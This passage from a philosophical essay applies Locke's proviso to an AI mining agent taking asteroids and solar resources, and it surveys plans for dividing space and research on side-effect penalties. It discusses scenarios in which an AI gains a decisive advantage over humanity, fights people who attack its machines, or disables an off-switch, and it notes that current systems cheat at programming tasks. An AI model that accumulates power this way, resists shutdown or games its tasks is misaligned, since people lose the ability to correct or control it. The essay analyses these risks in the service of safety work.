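where Y₀ is the starting output and k measures how much size speeds up growth. Take two economies that begin at 60 and 40 and don't trade, and set k at 1/6000, so that the larger starts by growing 1% a year and the smaller about 0.67%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
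| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so actual growth must fall below the formula's rate before then. But by year 99 the smaller economy has nearly tripled, and its people have become richer but irrelevant. Davidson admits that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade with one another grow like a single larger economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade together and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else combined. Davidson thinks AI might give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take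 the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75, which is 73% of world output.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on steps in many countries, and without the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print them, the United States would have to rediscover how to make those machines. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third but still leave the leader with more than half of the total, and that an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that let it pull ahead.

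Davidson takes copying more seriously. Followers can adopt technology that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To stop them, the leader's government would have to keep out spies and prevent its companies from selling many AI services and robots abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Much of the new machinery might be built abroad anyway, because most factories and workers are there. German workers might learn from American AI systems how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort. He thinks this would most likely come from an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states, although a small group that had seized power in a coup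 might also attempt it.

Members of an alliance might hesitate to shut others out, because the precedent could later be used against some of them. If 51 of a hundred equally rich people can shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25. Davidson answers that the members might accept the risk, share an ideology, or use AI to bind themselves not to split further. The risk is smaller for a single country, since its government could stop a breakaway group.

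### Making a lead permanent

All of this growth could take place on resources that already have owners. Davidson has a separate argument about unclaimed resources, especially solar energy in space. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output through better technology. Eventually it runs out of things to discover, the others catch up, and its share falls. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it still has them after the others have learned everything it knows.

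If countries take unowned resources in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead becomes permanent but doesn't grow. A country with 60% of world output that takes 60% of the new resources still has 60%. It increases its share only if the race is close to winner-takes-all, so that 60% of output is enough to win, say, 90% of the resources. Davidson thinks such a race is plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

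Simple arithmetic suggests the race could go this way if machines can quickly build more machines. Suppose the mining agent and a rival start with the same number of diggers and each doubles its diggers every year, but the rival starts later. The agent's share of the asteroids depends on how many times it can double its diggers before the rival starts. With a one-year head start, it always has twice as many diggers as the rival and gets about two-thirds of the asteroids before they run out. With a ten-year head start, it has 1,024 times as many and gets 99.9%. If diggers took thirty years to double, the same ten-year head start would give it only about 56%.

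In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that a country or company that took the solar system's resources first could dominate all others without military action, and without making any of them worse off in absolute terms. The race might then continue to other stars. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think that whoever settles a star system first could probably defend it, so the first claims might last indefinitely.

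Russia's expansion is a less peaceful historical example. Its territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better military technology, and the modern state still benefits from the land. This supports the claim that territory can outlast a technological lead. But people already lived on much of that land, so the example doesn't show that a country can come to dominate others by taking only what is unowned.

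Someone could also become dominant on Earth before anyone mines the asteroids on a large scale, and a rule about asteroids would then come too late to prevent it. According to Davidson, unless there is a winner-takes-all race, resources in space can preserve a country's dominance but can't create it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to become dominant without leaving Earth, including automated armies loyal to one person and exclusive deals for rare minerals.

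### A company instead of a country

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which is closer to the case of the mining agent and its principal. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, factories and other physical capital. The existing stock is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. But if the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

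Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years, and the company would probably lose its monopoly on AI before then. He called the outcome unlikely but plausible, and later added that fast enough doubling seemed more likely than he had first thought. A company could coordinate better than a country and could more easily refuse sales that would help rivals catch up, but its own government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

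Nine doublings might also require hundreds of times as much metal and energy, which the company would have to buy on Earth but could take in space.

### Which tests forbid it

Suppose the mining agent follows this path in space. It sells so much cheap metal that everyone on Earth gets richer, and it leaves Earth's land and sunlight alone. After ten years, it has a thousand times as much industrial capacity as everyone else combined.

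The agent passes Nozick's test. Nobody else could have used the asteroids during those years, everyone has gained from the metal, and the agent can easily pay whatever it comes to owe latecomers. Nozick counts only what people lose because they can no longer use the asteroids, so the agent would pass even if living at its mercy made people worse off, however much metal they got. The danger comes from what the agent can build with the asteroids, and would be just as great if nobody else had ever wanted one.

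One party can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings he suggested. But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer, each has the power to get its way only if the others can't stop it. The people on Earth have more metal than before but less power to stop the agent from doing what it wants.

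Most of the stricter tests don't forbid the path either. The agent owes no rent while nobody else can bid, and it can afford the rent once somebody can. It can also afford to bring everyone up to the sufficiency line. It passes Simmons's and Mack's tests as long as it stays in space, because people on Earth still have farms and shops that don't depend on it. Otsuka's test forbids the taking unless the agent shares its gains equally, but the agent can keep every asteroid if it may share them by paying people.

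The equal-share test would stop the agent sooner, but perhaps not soon enough. An agent that took exactly one person's share of the Sun's output would have far more energy than the rest of the world until other people could collect their own shares. Meanwhile, it could stop them from ever doing so, and nobody could enforce the rule against it.

Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination gives the clearest objection to an agent becoming dominant by taking resources first. The agent could then interfere with anyone at will, and on Pettit's view this makes people unfree even if the agent never interferes.

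### Later misuse and the sum of small takings

A defender of Nozick could reply that his proviso still applies after the taking, as it does to the owner of the only water hole. But this protects people only as long as the agent follows the proviso. By the time the agent can do serious harm with its holdings, it can also ignore a limit on their use, because people can't take the asteroids back from an owner with a thousand times as much industry.

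A ban on domination would restrain the agent earlier, but it would also apply to much more than the taking of unowned things. In the example of the two economies, the larger one reached 98% of total output without appropriating anything. If gaining that much power over others is wrong, it is wrong whether the power comes from factories or from asteroids, but the proviso applies only to taking unowned things such as asteroids.

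It would also be hard to say how many asteroids the agent could take before its lead became domination, especially as the answer changes when rivals grow. An agent that stops early may leave the rest to a worse one. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that newly valuable resources could reward whoever is most willing to grab them in this way. Pettit's idea suggests a limit that doesn't depend only on size, because even a very large owner doesn't dominate people who can reliably stop it. But people would have to keep that ability while the agent's holdings doubled every year.

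Judging each taking separately hides the problem. If the agent gets its lead from ten thousand equal asteroids, each contributes a hundredth of one per cent of that lead, and no single taking seems to matter. Nozick's proviso can be applied to the whole series, but the test is total loss to others, and these takings cause none. The series looks objectionable only if the agent's accumulated power is counted, so this reply depends on the ban on domination.

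Together, the two could work, and they may be easier to apply to an artificial agent than to generations of farmers, because the agent's principal may be able to inspect a single plan for all ten thousand asteroids. But they might miss a case in which three agents with different principals each took a third of the asteroids. None of the three would dominate the other two, yet everyone else might be as powerless as if one agent had taken them all.

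### May others stop a permissible taking?

Even if the agent does nothing wrong by taking the asteroids, it does not follow that people who stop it by force do wrong. It is not always wrong to prevent someone from doing what they are permitted to do, because permission to take a thing means only that taking it wrongs nobody, not that others have to make way. For example, two people hurrying towards the last empty seat on a train are both permitted to take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first.

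People may therefore take many steps to hold the agent back before it owns the asteroids. They may land there first, refuse to sell rockets and chips to the company it acts for, or agree on a treaty that keeps the asteroids common. They may also trade with one another instead of with the company. Davidson's argument about trade suggests this can work while the leader still has less than half of world output. Later, the agent might need nothing from anyone, and only force against its machines would stop it. The company owns those machines even where nobody owns the asteroid beneath them, so people need a separate justification for destroying the machines.

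Section 17 of Locke's *Second Treatise* may justify resisting an agent that took asteroids in order to rule people. Locke holds that anyone who tries to get another man into his absolute power puts himself into a state of war with him. He reasons that someone who wanted such power without the other man's consent would use it as he pleased, and might kill the other man. The argument applies less clearly to an agent that takes asteroids because it wants their metal for chess computers, and gains power over people only as a by-product.

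Nozick discusses a similar problem about preventive war. On the usual view, a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is merely growing stronger and might attack someday. Nozick considers explaining this by the principle that people may not forbid an act that is harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong, except when the act is a planned step toward that wrong.

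This principle may work differently for artificial agents. A ruler with a growing army still has to decide whether to use it. But if an agent's goals already ensure that it will seize the Earth once it is strong enough, it arguably has no further decision to make, and its mining is already part of the attack. If the agent would reliably respect other people however strong it became, it threatens nobody, and it would be wrong to bomb its diggers.

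People will often not know which kind of agent they face. Nozick discusses activities that only risk harming others, such as driving with epilepsy. He thinks people may forbid some of these if they compensate those the ban disadvantages. On that view, governments could perhaps halt the mining without proving that the agent would misuse its power. They might owe the company little, since having to stop at a few hundred asteroids would hardly leave it worse off than everybody else.

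So even when a taking is permissible, resisting it is often not wrong. But a weak proviso could still discourage people from resisting in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to intervene against an exclusive grab, while they still could, if it clearly violated international law. If governments accept a rule that permits the taking, they may hesitate during the only years when they could stop it.

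### When good conduct is not safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues more generally that an AI system can be moral without being safe, and vice versa. On his account, plausible moral rules guide most of what a morally aligned system does, while a safe system doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. A dishonest, abusive chatbot may be safe if it talks only to a few researchers who know not to take it seriously, and a system that follows a respectable moral theory may be moral but still dangerous.

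He examines deontological theories, which hold that people have duties that don't rest mainly on how good the consequences are:

- **Moderate theories** treat the reasons against harming people as much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Every new life contains some harm, so an agent might conclude that having children is wrong and try to prevent it.
- **Contractualist theories** can lead to the same conclusion, because many of them forbid serious harm without consent, and a child can't consent to being born.
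- **Non-aggregative theories** deny that a million deaths are worse than one. On one version, an agent that had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population would toss a weighted coin, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

D'Alessandro only briefly discusses libertarian duties, which rest on self-ownership and property. He thinks they may avoid some of these problems, but mentions the familiar worry about monopolists who appropriate all of a scarce vital resource. In a footnote, he imagines an agent that opposes people having children and permissibly acquires a large share of the Earth's resources. It refuses to sell them at affordable prices, so people can't afford families.

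A duty to respect property can also make an agent dangerous in a way its makers may not notice. In most of D'Alessandro's cases, an agent becomes dangerous by drawing a disturbing conclusion from its moral rules, and its makers might notice that conclusion. The mining agent simply pursues metal, which the rule permits it to take, and each step looks like ordinary business. The rule may also give the agent or its principal rights against other people. If owners may use force to defend their property, as many libertarians hold, the rule would let the agent fight people who attack its machines. The agent could then win a war for control of the solar system without having started the war or broken the rule.

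D'Alessandro thinks safety should take priority over moral conduct when there is a serious risk of catastrophe. One reason is that people can usually reverse a safety measure, but they can't reverse extinction or stop an agent that has gained a decisive advantage. They also can't be certain that they chose the right moral rules, or that the system learned them and will apply them correctly. So even if Nozick's test is the right account of ownership, people have reason to build agents that take less than it permits, since most of the asteroids will still be available if the restraint turns out to be unnecessary.

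D'Alessandro also cites the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined wise, benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought people would be right to resist out of loyalty to humanity, even if they couldn't fault the aliens' impartial reasoning. On this view, people might be right to resist an agent even if each of its takings was permissible. Loyalty seems a poor reason to wreck a harmless company's machines, but a much better reason to refuse to let an agent gain power over everyone.

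Such an agent is hard to make safe by adding an absolute ban on harm. As D'Alessandro points out, almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent that had to avoid every such chance couldn't act at all. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, someone has to choose that probability somewhat arbitrarily. A ban on takings that might lead to domination has the same problem, because each asteroid taken may slightly raise the chance of domination. A fixed limit on the agent's holdings would also be arbitrary, but the agent could apply it more reliably, because counting asteroids is much easier than estimating the chance that one more will let it dominate everyone else.

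## Proposals to divide space resources before anyone takes them

Governments could limit what any agent may take by agreeing who will own which space resources long before an agent reaches the asteroids. Rivals have a reason to agree while none of them knows who will get there first. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race for 100 units of resources, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that four times as many resources are worth only twice as much to a country. If all 100 units are worth 10 to it, then half of them are worth about 7 and an even chance of getting them all is worth 5, so both countries would rather split the resources than race.

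The split gets less equal as the race becomes more one-sided. A country with an 80% chance of winning would want at least 64 units, and its rival might accept as few as 4. A country that is sure to win has no selfish reason to share.

*Carving up the future* gives another reason to start early. Leaders will probably settle such questions in a hurry, so they may use whatever ideas are already circulating. For example, the first Geneva Convention grew out of a book by a Swiss businessman who had seen the aftermath of a battle. The Moon Agreement is a less encouraging precedent, because the countries most able to mine the Moon never joined it.

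### A claim for everyone

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed a division of this kind in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The division of space is in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group kept this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

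Under the plan, everyone receives a claim to part of the reachable universe, whatever they own or have done. With about ten billion people, each claim covers roughly a ten-billionth of it. The reachable universe contains about as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, so an average claim contains about as much as two Milky Ways. Owners have to obey a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture, but may otherwise use their claims as they like.

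People may also sell their claims for assets on Earth, and in the epilogue some people buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement considers making everyone wait before selling, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. A waiting period would give people time to find out what their claims were worth, but a few buyers could still collect most of the claims once it ended.

The supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. This would leave something for people who aren't born yet, whereas a single division among the living would treat them like Luper's eighteen disinherited children. Waiting a century would lose only a few hundred of 20 billion galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries a few out of reach each year.

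Finally, the epilogue sets aside 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. This reward seems unlikely to work as an incentive without making real altruism harder to identify. If people know that generosity will earn them galaxies, some will give money away as an investment. Judges could count only what people did before the reward was announced, but then it couldn't encourage anybody to behave better. The Lockean proviso doesn't depend on what anyone deserves, so this part of the plan has little to do with it.

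### What two galaxies would sell for

One critic of the plan objects that if people could sell their claims, the inequality of wealth that exists when advanced AI arrives would become permanent. Someone with a fortune in AI shares could buy thousands of galaxies, and his heirs or copies could keep them forever. The sellers would be rich by 2026 standards but would have no way to catch up.

The critic thinks this matters because extra galaxies, unlike extra bedrooms in a mansion, would stay useful to their owner. Their energy could run the computers that sustain a very long-lived mind. On this view, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. That is a serious inequality if each extra year is as good as the last, although someone might reasonably doubt that the trillionth year is. The assumption that extra resources keep their full value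 also makes an early agreement harder to reach. If 100 units are worth twice as much to a country as 50, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth as much as a guaranteed half, and the only reason to split is to avoid the expense and danger of the race.

The critic draws a comparison with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave ordinary Russians vouchers for shares in state companies. Everyone started equal, but many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry.

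How closely the plan would repeat this depends on why people sell. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If buyers spent 1% of that on all 20 billion galaxies, each galaxy would sell for $250, and a person could get $500 for a claim. Somebody who needed medicine would probably accept. But the plan would also pay every citizen a dividend, which Astral Codex Ten estimates at $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The AI Futures Project expects average real wealth to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. If the value of all assets grew as much and buyers still spent 1% of it, each person would get $100,000, or about three weeks' dividend.

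Few people would need to sell at that price. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that Earth has enough money to buy more than a small minority of the claims, even from people who care only a little about their part of the universe. This answers much of the comparison with Russia, where many people were desperate for cash. But some owners will have no interest in a galaxy they can never visit, and if a third of all owners sell to a hundred buyers, those buyers will own a third of the universe.

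Nozick would probably see nothing wrong with that. In his best-known argument about equality, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick asks how anyone could complain about the result if the fans started with fair shares and gave up the money willingly. The usual reply is that people who took no part in the exchange may have to live under the power it creates. A person who permanently sells two galaxies also decides what his descendants will have, while a fan who pays 25 cents hardly affects anyone else.

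The prospect of such sales could do harm long before anyone leaves the solar system. If people who have money when advanced AI arrives can buy galaxies permanently, people have a strong motive to make money quickly, take reckless risks and fight safety rules that might delay their profits. The supplement warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the years before it competing for advantage. The critic argues convincingly that free sale brings back the same incentive.

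### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to give everyone a share and forbid them to transfer it. Besides sales, the ban would cover loans secured on the share and thousand-year leases, since either could amount to a sale. American law already bans transfers of some other kinds of property. People can't assign their Social Security benefits to somebody else, and a "spendthrift" trust prevents the beneficiary from signing away future payments.

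The obvious drawback of banning sales is that it prevents trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ann values her galaxy at 1 and Bob values it at 10. If he buys it for 5, Ann gains 4 and Bob gains 5. A critic of such sales replies that we don't let people sell themselves into slavery either, even if they are willing. This comparison seems too strong, because Ann can sell a galaxy and remain free. Pension laws are a better model, since they protect people from a bad bargain they might make when they are short of money or don't understand what they own.

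The critic also doubts that the resources would lie idle, because an owner could have the material mined and sent home. Leases could also help, since an owner of sunlight near Earth could lease it out for ten years, earn an income and then decide again. But neither answer works well for the distant claims that make up nearly all of the plan. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. A thousand-year lease on part of it would expire long before the tenant arrived, so a ban on leases that long or longer would prevent almost all trade in Andromeda.

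A narrower ban might keep most of the benefit. If each person could sell up to nine-tenths of their claim, Bob could buy most of what he wanted and everyone would keep at least a fifth of a galaxy. That would satisfy any plausible sufficiency test. It would still allow very unequal holdings, so anyone who thinks such inequality is wrong in itself will want the full ban.

### Leaving distant regions for later

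The critic's other remedy is to divide only the space within 1,000 light years of Earth at first. Later generations would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell by some competition or civic process. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, about one for every 800 people now alive but only about a ten-thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. If existing wealth had to count in the first round for political reasons, the rich could gain an advantage there without getting the rest of the universe.

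Dividing resources in stages would also make mistakes easier to correct than dividing everything at once. If the first division turned out to favour people who had moved quickly or hired good lawyers, the next could use different rules.

But people who did well in one round would have more resources for winning the next. The critic accepts this and suggests some adjustment to keep later rounds fair. Stopping people from preparing for each contest would also be hard, so the jockeying the supplement hopes to avoid might return every thousand years. An equal division in each round would avoid that, but it would reward anyone who could increase the number of people on his side.

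Copying makes this a practical problem. Suppose a man copies himself, and the number of copies doubles every three years. Within a century, there will be more than eight billion copies. If ten billion other people are alive then and the next release of resources goes to everyone equally, the copies will get nearly half of it.

The critic would treat all copies of one person as a single claimant. He hopes the plan's universal rights would rule out the related trick of creating new people and forcing them to share their maker's aims. The second part of this answer is weak, since a maker may get loyal offspring by choosing their characters in advance, without forcing anyone who already exists. Officials would also find it hard to tell a loyal child from one designed to be loyal.

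Another possibility is to fix the list of claimants at the first release and let each person's later shares pass to their children and copies. Nobody would then gain by multiplying. But each of eight grandchildren would inherit an eighth of what an only grandchild would, and newcomers would depend on inheritance, even though the reason for waiting was to give them claims of their own.

### Renting out the Sun

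*Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a scheme in which each person has a right to one nine-billionth of the Sun's output. People can collect up to that amount with solar panels for free, but have to rent anything beyond it from others who aren't using their shares.

The owners set their prices in a central database, and a state-like body matches each large collector with the cheapest share still available. In the essay's example, the collector gets a bill for $283 and has thirty days to pay the share's owner. This combines equal shares with rent, and its advantage over dividing galaxies is that people could receive an income without selling anything permanently.

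The income might take a long time to arrive. If a company collected a tenth of the Sun's output, about eight billion people would still have shares to rent out, and competition among them would push the price towards zero. The essay raises the concern that charging early collectors would slow down solar power while it still benefited everyone, but the same competition would probably keep the charge small. The charge could then rise very quickly if the number of collectors kept doubling.

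A company that expected this would try to rent the shares early, for a dollar each and for as long as possible. The scheme therefore needs to limit the length of leases, for much the same reason that the critic of *AI 2040* wants to forbid sales. The essay also warns that a solar company might hire only people who agreed to let it use their sunlight at a low price. Matching every collector with an anonymous owner would prevent this, but people could then no longer choose what their share was used for.

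A reader of the essay suggests letting people put their shares directly into projects such as making Mars habitable, since one share is far more power than anybody could use for personal comforts. Large numbers of people could then support projects that no market would pay for. However, they might get no income from their shares, and providing income was the original purpose of the scheme.

Under the scheme in *Splitting the Sun Equally*, somebody could also run a million copies of himself, use their votes or shares to manipulate the market, and then put all but one into storage. Like any equal division of sunlight, the scheme needs extra protection for the light that falls on Earth. It covers only the solar system, so a company could avoid paying rent by going to the next star. The essay presents this as a benefit because people living around several stars would be harder to wipe out, but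 the company could still take everything around that star.

### Would the titles last?

In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. He criticises people who expect to exchange their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and thinks they fail to imagine how much would change. In the discussion of his essay, he asks whether you, if you were the superintelligence, would keep the universe or hand it to the less intelligent species that had built you.

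The question has less force if the superintelligence doesn't want the universe for itself. Scott Alexander replies that developers might succeed in training AI systems to follow a written specification, as they already try to do. The specification might tell a system to serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. A superintelligence that followed such instructions would have no reason to abolish property, and the officials and rich people in charge would have little reason to ask it to. Alexander says it isn't obvious that anything like property rights will survive, but he considers a future in which they do one of several worth taking seriously.

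Critics object that current systems don't reliably follow their specifications, since they sometimes cheat at programming tasks. Alexander accepts that the systems aren't fully aligned, and argues only that if people survive, it may be because the present method eventually worked. That seems a reasonable defence of planning for the possibility, but it doesn't show how likely the possibility is.

Another danger is that whoever controls the specification will change it. Alexander thinks it would be hard for the head of an AI company to do this secretly. The executive would have to replace the alignment staff with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, and several of OpenAI's earlier alignment teams left to found competitors. This argument is fairly reassuring about one ambitious executive, but less so about a company or government whose leaders agree with one another, because they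 could change the specification together and might not need to hide it.

*Dos Capital* lists further conditions that must hold for investors to end up owning galaxies. People must still own most of the capital and be able to make sensible decisions about it even when machines can outthink them. Governments must redistribute little and respect private claims indefinitely, at any scale. If there were five such conditions and each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about a third.

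Some titles may also last longer than others. If one family bought a million galaxies at $250 each, a government a thousand years later might well cancel the sale as unfair. It would have less reason to cancel equal shares that every citizen still held. This supports the critic's ban on sales, although an equal division wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence that didn't care about human titles.

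### Who would enforce the shares

All these schemes need an enforcer to stop people from taking more than they are entitled to. The schemes differ in what the enforcer has to watch and in what a very powerful party could do to them.

| Scheme | Reading of the proviso | What someone has to enforce | If one party could already take everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleable claims | Equal shares at the start, with no limit on later holdings | The boundaries between claims | It could ignore the claims or buy them at its own price |
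| Unsaleable claims | Equal shares for good, which also secure a minimum | The boundaries, and a ban on disguised sales | Owners would keep titles they couldn't use |
| Later release | Enough for later generations, and equal shares if each round is equal | A ban on entering unassigned regions | It could settle them before the next round |
| Rented sunlight | Equal shares with rent | Limits on collectors, and payment | It could stop paying |

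*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that all the economic power on Earth couldn't compete with the owner of a Dyson swarm, a huge fleet of solar collectors around the Sun. None of the proposals to divide space resources would constrain such an owner unless the owner's own AI systems already treated the shares as binding, so the shares would have to be in force before anybody built a swarm.

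*AI 2040* proposes to arrange this by keeping the main powers evenly matched. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that each side can inspect. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests developing human-level AI in a multilateral project, or giving democratic countries other than the United States a larger role in making chips. Either could help keep one country from getting far enough ahead to ignore the rest.

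Enforcement gets harder once settlers leave for other stars. If one colony seized somebody else's galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might prefer strengthening their own defences to punishing it. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The nightwatchman would monitor large factories and new AI systems in its colony, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. It could also enforce contracts between people too far apart to check on each other.

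To do all this, the machine would need a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the colony. It would protect the settlers from a neighbour who wanted to take everything, but they would be safe only as long as the machine did not take everything itself. On Pettit's view, they would be free only if they could reliably control it. Forethought proposes that legitimate authorities be able to update the machine's rules, but the result of a vote on Earth would take millions of years to reach a distant galaxy.

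A fault could also affect every colony if all the nightwatchmen had the same design. Using many designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was defective. Forethought fears that a single lawless colony might do enormous damage far beyond its own star. Forethought would probably oppose the whole proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a short list of rules.

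## Turning the proviso into a rule an artificial agent can follow

Under any scheme for dividing space resources, somebody has to check who has taken too much, and it would help if agents checked their own takings first. But an agent can't apply the phrase "enough, and as good" until its designers have turned it into something the agent can calculate. They have to settle at least six things:

- which resources the rule covers, and whether using a thing up counts as well as claiming it
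- who the claimants are
- what the agent measures for each claimant, such as income, energy or the range of things they could do
- the baseline
- how far ahead the agent looks
- what the agent does when a taking fails the test

Philosophers still disagree about the baseline and the claimants, so the designers will have to pick a side.

Let A_i(x, T) be the most that claimant i can achieve by time T if the world is in state x. Let x be the world after the taking and b the baseline. As a side constraint, the proviso is then:

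A_i(x, T) ≥ A_i(b, T) for every claimant i

The agent may take the resource only if this condition holds for each claimant separately, so a gain to ninety-nine people can't make up for a loss to the hundredth. Other readings of the proviso change the right-hand side. Under Nozick's test, b is the world in which the resource stayed open to all. Under the sufficiency test, a fixed amount replaces A_i(b, T).

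The choice of T can change whether a taking passes. Suppose the agent pays each of a hundred people 3 units a year. Open use would have given each person 2 a year for ten years and 8 a year after that, once they had agents of their own. Over ten years each person gets 30 units instead of 20, so the taking passes. Over twelve years the totals are equal, at 36. Over thirteen years each person gets 39 instead of 44, and the taking fails. If the taking had to pass in every year, it would fail in the eleventh.

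What the agent measures matters as much. Counting units is simple, but it leaves out Cohen's point about people losing control of their working lives. To count that loss, the agent needs a model of what each person could do.

When a taking fails the proviso, the agent could leave the resource alone, take less, or pay the people who would lose. But every option may fail. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention a constraint that total human power must never fall below its starting level, and warn that it may be impossible to meet. If a drought is about to halve everyone's harvest, for example, even doing nothing might break the rule. This problem disappears if the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, because doing nothing then always passes.

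### Penalties for closing off options

The closest technical work began with the smaller problem of unintended damage. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Nobody can list everything that matters, so researchers looked for a general measure of how much an agent's actions limit what can be done later. Most of them worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

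Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s falls short of s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To define d, they first give a score R(x; y) to how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. With their discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all |S| possible states y:

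d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

If an action puts 20 of 100 states out of reach, and each would have scored 1 in the baseline, then d is 0.2. States that become easier to reach don't reduce d.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint because a constraint can be too rigid. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. But a penalty of fixed weight allows an agent to do harm if it gains enough. Suppose the agent can make 1,000 units by taking the hundred people's resource without compensating them, so that they lose 200. With β at 6, the penalty is 1,200, so the agent leaves the resource alone. If it could make 10,000 units from the same resource, it would take it. The side constraint would forbid the taking in both cases.

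The experiments used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. They are now mainly of historical interest as tests of learning, but they show clearly how a baseline can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent moves to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour.

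An inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, solved this problem but created another. In a second gridworld, the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so the intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Agents with the discounted penalty collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt.

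The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both mistakes. It compares the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the agent is penalized once for each change. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to predict what would follow from each state if it did nothing more.

In a third gridworld, the agent had to move a box that blocked its path. A cruder measure, based only on how hard it was to get back to the baseline state, gave the maximum penalty both for pushing the box aside and for jamming it in a corner. With each of the three baselines, this measure failed the test and relative reachability passed. A proviso with the cruder measure's flaw would treat melting down one asteroid the same as melting down a thousand.

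### Limiting the agent's own power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could score on goal i if it now took action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes:

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

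The weight λ serves the same purpose as β. Turner and colleagues picked 30 extra goals at random and tested the agent in five gridworlds, which covered behaviors such as trapping a crate, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. An agent that planned several steps ahead with this penalty passed all five tests. In the crate test, as few as five random goals were enough. This seems to be because drastic actions make most goals harder to achieve at once, so protecting a few goals protects many others.

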